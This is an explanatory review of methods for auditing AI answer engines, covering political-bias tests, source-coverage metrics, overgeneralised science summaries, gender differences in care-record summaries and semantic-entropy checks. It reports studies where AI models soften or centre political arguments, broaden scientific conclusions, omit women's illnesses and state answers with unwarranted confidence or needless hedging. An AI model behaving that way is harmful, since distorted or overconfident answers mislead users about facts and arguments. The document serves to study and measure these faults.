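In most of the mismatches, Gemini had labeled the summary centrist. But Gemini was one of the models that labeled too many articles centrist, and it probably did the same with summaries. Labeling everything centrist would score 33.3% on the faithful summaries, not far below the actual 41% to 44%. If Gemini would have labeled the original article centrist too, its label for the summary doesn't show that the summarizing model changed anything.

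The results for the right-leaning instruction are more informative. Gemini recognised 83.4% of Grok 4's summaries as right-leaning, so the other models' lower scores probably reflect milder writing. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious about politics. That is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without such training.

The judge may also explain much of the conflict with the equal-thirds test. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues' classifier put only 6.8% of Llama's output in the centre, whereas Gemini's errors tended towards the centre across all the models. The tasks differed, but probably not enough to explain such different results.

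An answer engine that consistently shifts views toward the centre is systematically biased, because centrism is also a political position. The harm depends on what the user asked. Someone who wants to know what a columnist argued needs the argument stated as strongly as the columnist made it, and attributed to them. If the column called on the council to resign, summarising it as a piece that "discusses the council's record" misreports it. Someone who asks what happened at the council meeting loses little if the answer leaves out loaded adjectives.

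Taking a middle position is worst in a factual dispute where one side has most of the evidence, because the resulting answer is less accurate than the well-supported claim.

The browser summaries toned down 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger. Xia and colleagues note that a journalist's tone and emphasis can convey how urgent or important an event is, so toning an article down can remove information. An auditor could separate changes in tone from missing content by listing an article's main facts and arguments, checking which ones appear in the summary, and only then rating the tone.

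### Paired political prompts

An auditor can use a paired test to check for slant without defining the political centre. The auditor makes the same request on behalf of each side, such as an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another for the Republicans', and compares the quality of the two replies.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mainly from US politics. The requests included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

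- Even-handedness, or whether both replies were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.
- Opposing perspectives, or whether a reply acknowledged the other side.
- Refusals.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 Maverick (66%). The gaps among the top four are too small to mean much.

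GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the test setup. Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that asks for balance on political topics but ran GPT-5 without one, and Anthropic found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. However, Gemini also had no system prompt and still came first.

Scores on this measure have hardly changed since. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. These scores are so close to 100% that the measure can't show much further improvement. Other measures still can. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions.

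Parity is also a limited standard. Two equally weak essays would pass, and two equally polished ones might pass even if one relied on a false claim. A model that writes equally good speeches for both parties may still give a slanted answer to a direct question about a tax cut.

### OpenAI's five wordings

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a related test with five questions on each of 100 topics. The wording of the questions ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

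Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. A 30% drop from either score is only 0.03 to 0.04 points. The sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero either, so some of the remaining measured bias comes from strict grading.

Charged liberal questions made the models' answers less balanced than charged conservative questions did. This could be a real asymmetry, but the paired questions differ in more than their politics. On the border, the charged liberal question is why the country funds a policy it already has, while the charged conservative question is why it doesn't use the military. One may be harder to answer neutrally, whatever its politics.

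OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure counts every response, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, nearly 10% of the political ones could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

OpenAI left web search out of the test because search relies on separate systems for finding and choosing sources. This is the test's most important limit for answer engines, since an engine can word every sentence neutrally and still slant its answers by using mostly one side's pages.

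### Developers grading their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own models to grade their own models. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* objects that no third party reviewed OpenAI's test and that a good result serves the company's interests. Anthropic had a similar incentive. According to Fortune (2025), it published its results while the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against "woke AI".

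Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave two competitors higher scores than either Claude model, so simple favouritism doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's results. Anthropic also had other models grade some of the replies. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise.

As with Forum AI's judges, high agreement means less when most answers pass. Two graders that each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

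The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a check on 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply said only that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs for lack of substance. Claude's standard seems closer to what a user would want, but it means Llama 4's 66% partly reflects how strict the grader was.

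Shared blind spots are a bigger concern than favouritism. If Claude and GPT-5 both learned from similar text that a loaded term is neutral, neither will penalise it, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable. People from opposing parties, grading without knowing which model wrote each reply, would be more likely to notice the slant. Forum AI comes closer to this by having experts from both main US parties set the standard for neutrality. Anthropic has at least published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with their own graders.

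### One-sided answers to debate questions

Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its replies. Both figures can be right because many of the prompts asked for a one-sided essay. Leaving out the other side is a more serious fault when someone asks an open question about a contested issue.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) tested for one-sided answers in AI search engines and in research agents, which search for longer and write reports. The method splits an answer into statements and sorts them into those for and those against the proposition being debated. An answer is one-sided unless it contains both kinds. Both types of product often gave one-sided and highly confident answers to debate questions. The research agents were less overconfident, but their answers were still largely one-sided.

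This measure is crude, since an answer can pass with a single sentence about what critics think. It also doesn't reveal a party leaning, because an engine whose answers support whatever view the question implies would be one-sided every time but favour neither party overall.

An auditor could help tell these cases apart by asking why a city should ban cars from its centre and, separately, why it shouldn't. An engine that argues for the ban in one answer and against it in the other is following the question's framing. If it supports the ban both times, it either has a political slant or has found much better evidence on that side, and someone would have to read the evidence to find out which.

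### Effects on readers

A slanted summary matters more if it changes what people think. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, one that emphasised harms, or no summary.

The researchers report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In the results below, positive values mean more favourable views than in the group without a summary.

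| Effect (*d*) | Benefits emphasised | Harms emphasised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

A *d* of 0.25 is small. If attitudes follow a bell curve, there is about a 57% chance that a random person who saw the benefits summary would have a more favourable attitude than one who saw no summary, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. But people who saw opposite summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart, which is a substantial gap for one paragraph on a search page.

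Only the summaries about harms significantly changed policy support. But their effect did not differ significantly from that of the summaries about benefits (*p* = 0.097), so the results don't show that summaries about harms are more persuasive. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue or trusted AI more.

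The experimenters slanted these summaries on purpose, so the results show what a slanted summary can do, not how often real ones do it. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. In this Yale-led experiment, 1,912 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 for the teaching of ethnic minorities' history. They read either Wikipedia's account or one of three GPT-4o summaries: a default version, a version with a liberal framing or a version with a conservative framing. They then rated their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

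| Text | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The liberal framing significantly affected liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative framing significantly affected only conservatives. These results are good evidence that framing can shift opinions even when the facts are accurate.

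The evidence about GPT-4o's default summaries is weaker. Their effect was significant overall but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect within each group. Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a difference of 0.1 points.

The experiment shows that GPT-4o's default account moved readers' opinions to the left relative to Wikipedia's account. Because Wikipedia was the reference point, the result doesn't establish which account was closer to neutral. A group that read no account would have shown whether Wikipedia also moved opinions, and in which direction.

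Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, said in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects were modest but "could compound" for people who often use chatbots for facts. The effects could also fade within days, or cancel out if summaries on other subjects lean the other way. Researchers could test this by giving people summaries from the same engine on many subjects for several weeks, then measuring their opinions again a month after the last summary.

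## What summaries leave out or overstate

A summary can mislead without favouring a political side. It may rely almost entirely on one of its sources, omit the limits researchers put on a finding, or describe a woman's illness in less detail than a man's. Each distortion needs its own test because the auditor needs different material, besides the summary, to detect it.

### From an answer back to its sources

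In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, to AI Overviews, ordinary Google results, Perplexity's search paired with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with and without web search. The queries came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches from around 2018. Google showed an AI Overview for 57.8% of them.

A citation audit like that of Xu and colleagues asks whether any cited page supports a given claim. *Answer Bubbles* measures coverage, which is how much of the answer each cited page supports. The researchers calculated it for a sample of answers in four steps:

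1. GPT-4o mini split each answer into atomic claims, about 16 per answer. In the example in its instructions, one sentence about how Python and Java are both popular but differ in three ways becomes five claims.
2. Software downloaded the cited pages and cut their text into overlapping passages of about 100 words.
3. A small language model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, estimated the probability that each passage supports each claim.
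4. For each page, the researchers took the highest probability for each claim and averaged these across the answer's claims.

A page with a coverage of 0.8 therefore supports roughly 80% of the answer.

Equal Coverage (EC) measures how unevenly an answer draws on its pages. If the answer to query *q* cites *K* pages, *p*(*q*,*k*) is the coverage of page *k*, and *p̄*(*q*) is the average coverage of all *K* pages:

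EC(*q*) = (1/*K*) Σ |*p*(*q*,*k*) − *p̄*(*q*)|

Suppose an answer cites three pages with coverages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the gaps from it are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and EC is 0.6/3 = 0.2. Despite the name, a higher score means less equal coverage.

Coverage Parity (CP) looks for patterns across many answers. The auditor sorts the pages into types, such as short, medium and long, and finds how far each type's coverage is from the average for its answer. If *A* is the set of types:

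CP = (1/|*A*|) Σ |average of *p*(*q*,*k*) − *p̄*(*q*) for pages of type *a*|

In AI Overviews, short pages were 17.7 percentage points below average, medium pages 1.5 above and long pages 4.6 above. CP for length is therefore (0.177 + 0.015 + 0.046)/3, or 0.079. CP would be close to zero if individual answers were uneven but no type of page consistently gained or lost.

### Which pages the answers used

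CP ignores whether a type of page gained or lost, so the separate differences are more informative.

| Coverage compared with the answer's average (points) | AI Overviews | GPT-4o mini with search | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social media and forums | −22.1 | Too few pages | Too few pages |
| Pages with negative sentiment | −13.8 | −3.7 (not significant) | −10.1 |
| Government pages | −3.5 | −4.2 | −4.6 |
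| Wikipedia | +5.4 | +2.6 | +9.6 |
| Pages under 200 words | −17.7 | −13.4 | −14.4 |
| Pages over 800 words | +4.6 | +3.9 | +5.0 |

The average page cited in an AI Overview had a coverage of about 45%. A typical forum page was 22 points lower, so it supported only about half as much of the answer.

Huang, Goyal and colleagues conclude that biases in choosing sources get worse when the system writes the answer. The Google data fit this conclusion for social media and forums, which supplied 13.4% of ordinary search results but only 8.5% of AI Overview citations, and the answers then made little use of them. The data don't fit it for encyclopedias, which made up 11.0% of ordinary results and 10.3% of AI Overview citations, so their advantage appeared only when the system wrote the answer.

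### How much comes from page length

The fourth step of the method favours long pages because it takes the highest probability among a page's passages, so a page with 20 passages has 20 chances to match a claim. If each passage independently had a 5% chance of matching by accident, the page would have a 64% chance of matching (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The researchers checked for this on a smaller sample by averaging the probabilities across a page's passages instead of taking the highest. The deficit for short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. Short pages went from 14.8 points below average to 1.8 above for GPT-4o mini, and from 14.5 below to 0.7 above for Perplexity. Much of the apparent preference for long pages therefore came from using the highest passage probability.

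Averaging has the opposite fault, since a long page that states a claim outright in one of its 20 passages may score only about 0.05 for that claim. The check shows that the length result depends on the method, but it doesn't show how large the true effect is.

Length could also explain part of the results for Wikipedia, whose articles are often long, and for forums, where posts are often short. The researchers report the check only for length. Comparing forum pages with other pages of the same length would help separate the effect of length from the effect of page type.

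Missing text could also be a cause. Reddit supplied 149 of the analyzed pages, and its average deficit matched that of the whole social category. If the software saved a Reddit post without all its replies, an answer based on the missing replies would seem to have ignored the page. The researchers didn't have people check the extracted claims or the support scores, so it's hard to know how common such errors were.

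### Why uneven coverage isn't necessarily bias

An answer about the Pellerby footbridge might take four facts from the council's history page and one from a notice about the reopening. The two sources would have coverages of 0.8 and 0.2, giving an EC of 0.3, even though the answer would have nothing wrong with it. Another answer could cite three copies of the same press release and get a perfect EC of zero.

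Equal Coverage makes more sense in its original form. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* to compare groups with different views, such as positive and negative reviews of a product. A summary of those reviews should clearly represent both groups, but there is no similar reason to treat every cited web page equally.

Li and colleagues also scored a "summary" of randomly picked sentences. On political news, random sentences scored 0.078 and the 13 language models scored between 0.078 and 0.127, so no model was more even-handed than random selection. *Answer Bubbles* has no such baseline, which makes its average EC of 0.177 for AI Overviews hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini with search scored 0.164, but the difference between the two systems was no longer significant on the 338 queries for which both had a score.

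To show bias, an auditor would need evidence that the neglected pages contained something the answer should have included. A negative page may be a critical review or a plain account of a war. The coverage method can't detect important omissions, because it starts from the claims in the answer.

*Answer Bubbles* sometimes describes coverage as the share of a source's content that reached the summary, but its formula measures the share of the summary that the source supports. If all ten claims in an answer came from one 5,000-word page, that page's coverage would be 1, even if the answer left out nearly everything else on the page.

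To find omissions, an auditor has to split the sources into claims, have people mark the ones that matter to the question, and check which of those appear in the answer. This requires the full text of every source, including pages that the engine retrieved but the answer doesn't cite, and outsiders usually can't identify those uncited pages.

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied Reddit Answers, an AI search feature that draws only on Reddit discussions. They submitted 10,000 queries three times each and downloaded the full threads behind the answers, which contained 14.68 million comments. This let them compare the comments that Reddit Answers used with those it left out from the same thread.

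Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was also more likely to pick formal or directive comments than accounts of personal experience, and it removed much of the remaining first-person language when it rewrote them. This is a loss to someone who wants to know what living with a diagnosis is like. But prominent comments may be more useful, since other users voted for them. Goyal and colleagues could test this by having people rate the selected and rejected comments without seeing the votes.

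### Fewer tentative words

Huang, Goyal and colleagues also counted tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and words of certainty, such as "always".

| | GPT-4o mini, no search | GPT-4o mini with search | AI Overviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tentative words | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Certainty words | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Average length of answer | 87 words | 140 words | 83 words |

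Compared with GPT-4o mini without search, tentative language was 40% less common with search and 60% less common in AI Overviews. Certainty words were also less common, by about 30% with search and 50% in AI Overviews. The paper's abstract overstates the result by describing confidence language as preserved, although tentative language did fall more.

These percentages are shares of all words, and the answers with search were longer. GPT-4o mini used about two tentative words per answer with or without search, so its percentage seems to have fallen mainly because its answers got longer. AI Overviews averaged less than one tentative word per answer, but they run on a different model, so search may not be the cause. Perplexity's answers, at 2.2%, were nearly as tentative as GPT-4o mini's answers without search.

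Less hedging may also be justified, because a date that a model has just looked up is more likely to be correct. To tell whether an answer sounds too certain, an auditor has to compare its wording with its accuracy, as in a calibration test, or with the wording of its sources, and *Answer Bubbles* made neither comparison.

### Conclusions broader than the research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, did compare summaries with the wording of their sources. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, and looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

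- A statement about a particular group becomes a generic one, with no "some" or "75%". "Among adults in this trial, the drug reduced pain" might become "the drug reduces pain".
- A result in the past tense moves to the present tense.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, leaving out the dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

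Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a conclusion that was broad in at least one of these ways. The table gives the figure for summaries of the same abstracts.

| Summaries with a broad conclusion | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
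| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies usually made it overgeneralise more. The paper's abstract gives an overgeneralisation rate of 26–73% for LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek "even when explicitly prompted for accuracy", but that range covers all the prompts. With the accuracy prompt alone, the rate was 60–73%, counting only the excess over the original 20%.

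The paper recommends Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. That is weak support for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries drew broad conclusions twice as often as the originals. They contained only one fewer broad conclusion than ChatGPT-4.5's summaries, whose difference from the originals was barely statistically significant.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human ones, which the broadcasters' study of news answers did not do. For 100 medical articles, they compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

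Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it, so an odds ratio of 4.85 doesn't mean that broad conclusions were nearly five times as common in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would too, a little over twice as many. The experts were also writing for other experts, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often than they did.

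The biggest doubt about the paper's headline rates is that they may be close to a count of tense changes. For the older models, the paper breaks the results down by type, and in every condition the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. The generic statements were also in the present tense by definition. Tense changes vary greatly in importance, and changing "reduced" to "reduces" matters less than leaving out that a drug trial lasted 26 weeks.

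The standard was also the original text, not the evidence behind it, so a summary that faithfully repeated an exaggerated abstract would have passed. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) suggests this risk is real. In some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study used only one model and one publisher's journals, but its finding matters because answer engines can often read only the abstract of a paywalled paper.

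### Overstatement in newer models

Two 2026 studies tested newer models for related problems, but neither repeated the summary test. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate scientific conclusions in generic, past-tense and hedged wording. Laypeople considered the generic versions more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore mean something narrower than a lay reader understands. The models' ratings are only indirect evidence of how they write summaries.

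*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra, on 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers, which the systems could not find in their searches. The systems had to say whether anyone had already studied each question. In 43 cases they described an earlier paper as answering the question or differing from it in only one main respect, such as the method, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong.

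When Zyskind had the systems check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of these 34 overstatements. The error rate was high partly because the test used questions that no earlier paper had fully answered. In a separate test, with questions that differed from a published study in only one respect, most descriptions of the cited papers were right.

The results also show why counting tentative words can mislead. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Most of the other answers hedged by suggesting that earlier work had covered much of the question. When Zyskind used a template to build each answer from the model's yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the papers, the share of plain answers rose to 95%. This would be a simple improvement for a product, but the answers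 would be just as plain when the model's judgment was wrong.

### One care record, two genders

A paired test can reveal distortion without a human summary or an agreed list of important facts. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made a male and a female version of each of 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from a London council's records. Rickman used software to check that the two versions matched in structure, and removed cases that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

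Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries (617 × 2 × 4 × 6). Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Those by two models from 2019, BART and T5, showed some, and those by Google's Gemma showed the most.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
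| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects Gemma's habit of opening women's summaries with phrases such as "The text describes", while it more often described men directly.

The average difference was small, at about 3.9 physical health terms per summary for women and 4.1 for men, but some pairs differed much more. In one pair, the male version listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the female version mentioned only "subsequent health complications". A care manager who read the female version might well consider the case less urgent, although Rickman didn't test whether the summaries changed anyone's decisions.

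Such a gap could mean that Gemma left out a woman's illness or invented one for a man. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original records and found only 18 cases across the four models, so the differences came mainly from omission.

Rickman also tested the measuring tools on the original records before using them on the summaries. One sentiment scorer gave different scores to male and female versions of the same record, so Rickman excluded it. Without this check, the scorer's bias could have looked like bias in the summaries.

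The models' output was partly random, so two summaries of the same record would differ. One mismatched pair is therefore weak evidence that a model treats men and women differently, and the case against Gemma is based on patterns across thousands of summaries. The two newer models, Llama 3 and Gemma, date from 2024, so the results don't show how current products behave.

Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) applied the paired design to ChatGPT-5.0 in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts for letters about applicants for surgical training, changing only the name and pronouns, and compared the letters on 32 measures of language. With 32 comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The letters weren't summaries of an existing record, so this test can detect differences in wording but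 not the omission of a recorded illness.

The paired design is harder to apply to a public answer engine because the auditor controls the question but not the pages the engine finds. If someone asks about treatment for a 70-year-old woman and then for a 70-year-old man, the engine may find different pages, some of which should differ for medical reasons. To test only how the engine writes its summaries, an auditor would have to supply both versions of the source text with search turned off.

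## Checking a single answer

Most people ask a question once and see one answer. In 2026, the British charity Full Fact, which had earlier counted 39 major chatbot errors, studied how much a single answer can hide. Its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The charity published the results that autumn in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

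The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that five models were tested. They were probably Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five chatbots named in TRT Haber's mid-October story about an accuracy test, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

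Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. The most common faults were presenting old figures or policies as current and, in several chatbots, describing rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. For instance, voters need ID at English council elections but not at Scottish ones, so "you must show ID to vote" is wrong for someone voting in a Scottish council election.

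Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines a consistent chatbot as one that gives materially the same answer over time and when people word the question differently. Full Fact found a few clear failures, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day helps explain an error as well as find it. If the chatbot gives last year's benefit rate on every day of a 70-day test, it probably relies on an outdated page or old training data. If it gives the old rate on only seven scattered days, it can find the right figure but sometimes doesn't. In that case, someone who asks only once has a 90% chance of missing the error.

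A changed answer isn't always a fault. In Full Fact's earlier trial, chatbots that corrected themselves after a few days often cited the charity's own articles, so they had new information to draw on. A chatbot can also be consistently wrong, for example by giving last year's rate on all 70 days. Twenty-two questions about British life are too few to rank chatbots reliably, but they are enough to show how answers go wrong.

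### What one answer can show

One good piece of evidence can prove a claim false. If the council's records show that the hypothetical Pellerby footbridge opened in 1913, an answer that gives 1931 is wrong, whatever the engine answers on other days. It is just as easy to show that a claim is unsupported, because the reader only has to compare it with the cited page.

An omission is harder to see, because nothing in the answer points to it. The Pellerby answer quoted shopkeepers who opposed the closure and left out residents who had asked for it. A reader could find this out from the cited newspaper story if the reporter had interviewed those residents. If only the minutes of a council meeting mentioned them, the reader would have to find the minutes without a citation.

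Poor calibration doesn't show in one answer at all. Suppose an engine states 90% confidence and is wrong. A perfectly calibrated engine makes such an error one time in ten. An overconfident engine that is right only 70% of the time at that confidence makes it three times in ten. The error is therefore only three times as likely from the overconfident engine:

P(error | right 70% of the time) / P(error | right 90% of the time) = 0.30/0.10 = 3

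A reader who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of overconfidence at 75%. A reader who had good reason to trust the engine and started at 10% should raise that estimate only to 25%.

Checking more answers eventually shows whether an engine is overconfident, but it can take many. Suppose a reader checks 20 answers given at 90% confidence. If six are wrong, that result is about 22 times as likely from an overconfident engine that is right 70% of the time as from one that is right 90% of the time (3⁶ × (0.7/0.9)¹⁴). If four are wrong, it's only about 1.5 times as likely, so the reader has learned almost nothing about which kind of engine it is.

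Bias raises the same difficulty, but the numbers are less exact. Suppose an even-handed engine with room for one quotation would quote the shopkeepers half the time, and an engine that favours business would quote them 80% of the time. The biased engine is then 1.6 times as likely to quote them, so seeing them quoted is weaker evidence than the confident error. In practice nobody knows either percentage, so even this modest conclusion would need support from other answers.

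### Splitting the answer and opening the links

The most direct way for a reader to check an answer is to split it into single claims, look up the important ones and open the pages it cites. Auditors use the same method on a larger scale.

Splitting an answer into claims takes some care. "The council said the bridge was unsafe" contains one claim about what the council said and another about the bridge, and a council notice can prove only the first. Words such as "all", "only" and "certainly" also need checking, because one of them can make an answer wrong even when every date and name is right.

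Few people will check every claim in an answer. AI Overviews in the audit by Xu and colleagues had 13 claims on average, and checking them all at a minute each would take longer than many ordinary searches. Checking a few at random doesn't help much, because if one of the 13 is unsupported, three checks will find it only 23% of the time. It makes more sense to start with the claim that would change what the reader does. A person planning a walk across the Pellerby bridge should check the claim about its June reopening but doesn't need to check its length.

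Opening the link will reveal that June is only a target, but checking the number of rusty piers takes the inspectors' report as well.

Readers seldom open the sources cited in an AI answer. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang et al.) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study of how people behaved when Google showed an AI Overview. They clicked ordinary result links about half as often as on pages without one, and clicked a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits. Pew took these figures from browsing records, which makes them more dependable than surveys that ask people how often they check.

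Many searches, such as how many ounces are in a pound, need no check, so the 1% doesn't mean that people are careless the other 99% of the time. But it does mean that an overview with a bad claim could appear 100 times and send about one reader to a source, and that reader might well open a different page from the one needed to check the claim.

### Asking again

A reader who doesn't want to open links can ask the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, because a chatbot that can see its previous answer may repeat it. If the answers differ in substance, at least one is wrong, unless the facts have changed or the question has more than one reasonable answer.

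In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question repeatedly and measured how widely the answers varied. They first grouped the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implied the other. For example, "1913" and "It opened in 1913" form one group. "Before the First World War" doesn't belong in that group, because 1913 implies it but it doesn't imply 1913.

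If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is:

H = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

The result is in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. Suppose ten requests for the bridge's opening date produce 1913 six times, 1931 three times and 1920 once. The calculation is:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

| How ten answers divide | Semantic entropy (nats) |
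| --- | --- |
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| All different | 2.30 |

(This version counts answers. Farquhar and colleagues also used one that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which an ordinary user can't see.)

Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for a version without this grouping. These were open-weight models from around 2023, answering without search, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

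For longer text, the researchers split a biography into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions several times. A reader can do something similar by hand, asking separately when the bridge opened and how many piers have rust instead of requesting the whole Pellerby answer again.

The entropy depends only on how the answers divide. If the model had said 1931 six times and 1913 three times, the result would still be 0.90, even though the most common answer would be wrong. Ten identical answers give an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly acknowledged this limit. They designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and it can't detect an error that a model has learned consistently.

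That limit is more serious when an engine uses search. A date invented from memory will often vary between answers, but if every request leads to the same false page, the answers will agree. Asking repeatedly about Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog championship, for instance, would probably have made the ranking look more reliable.

Two later methods address other weaknesses, but both need data from inside the model. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids repeated requests by training a small classifier to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to distinguish between sets of answers that all agree, using the raw scores from which the model calculates its word probabilities.

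A person repeating a question by hand will also stop long before ten tries. If an engine's answers divide 60%, 30% and 10%, three tries will all match about 24% of the time (0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³), so three matching answers are only mildly reassuring. A disagreement is much more informative, because it shows that the reader needs to open a source.

### Asking another system

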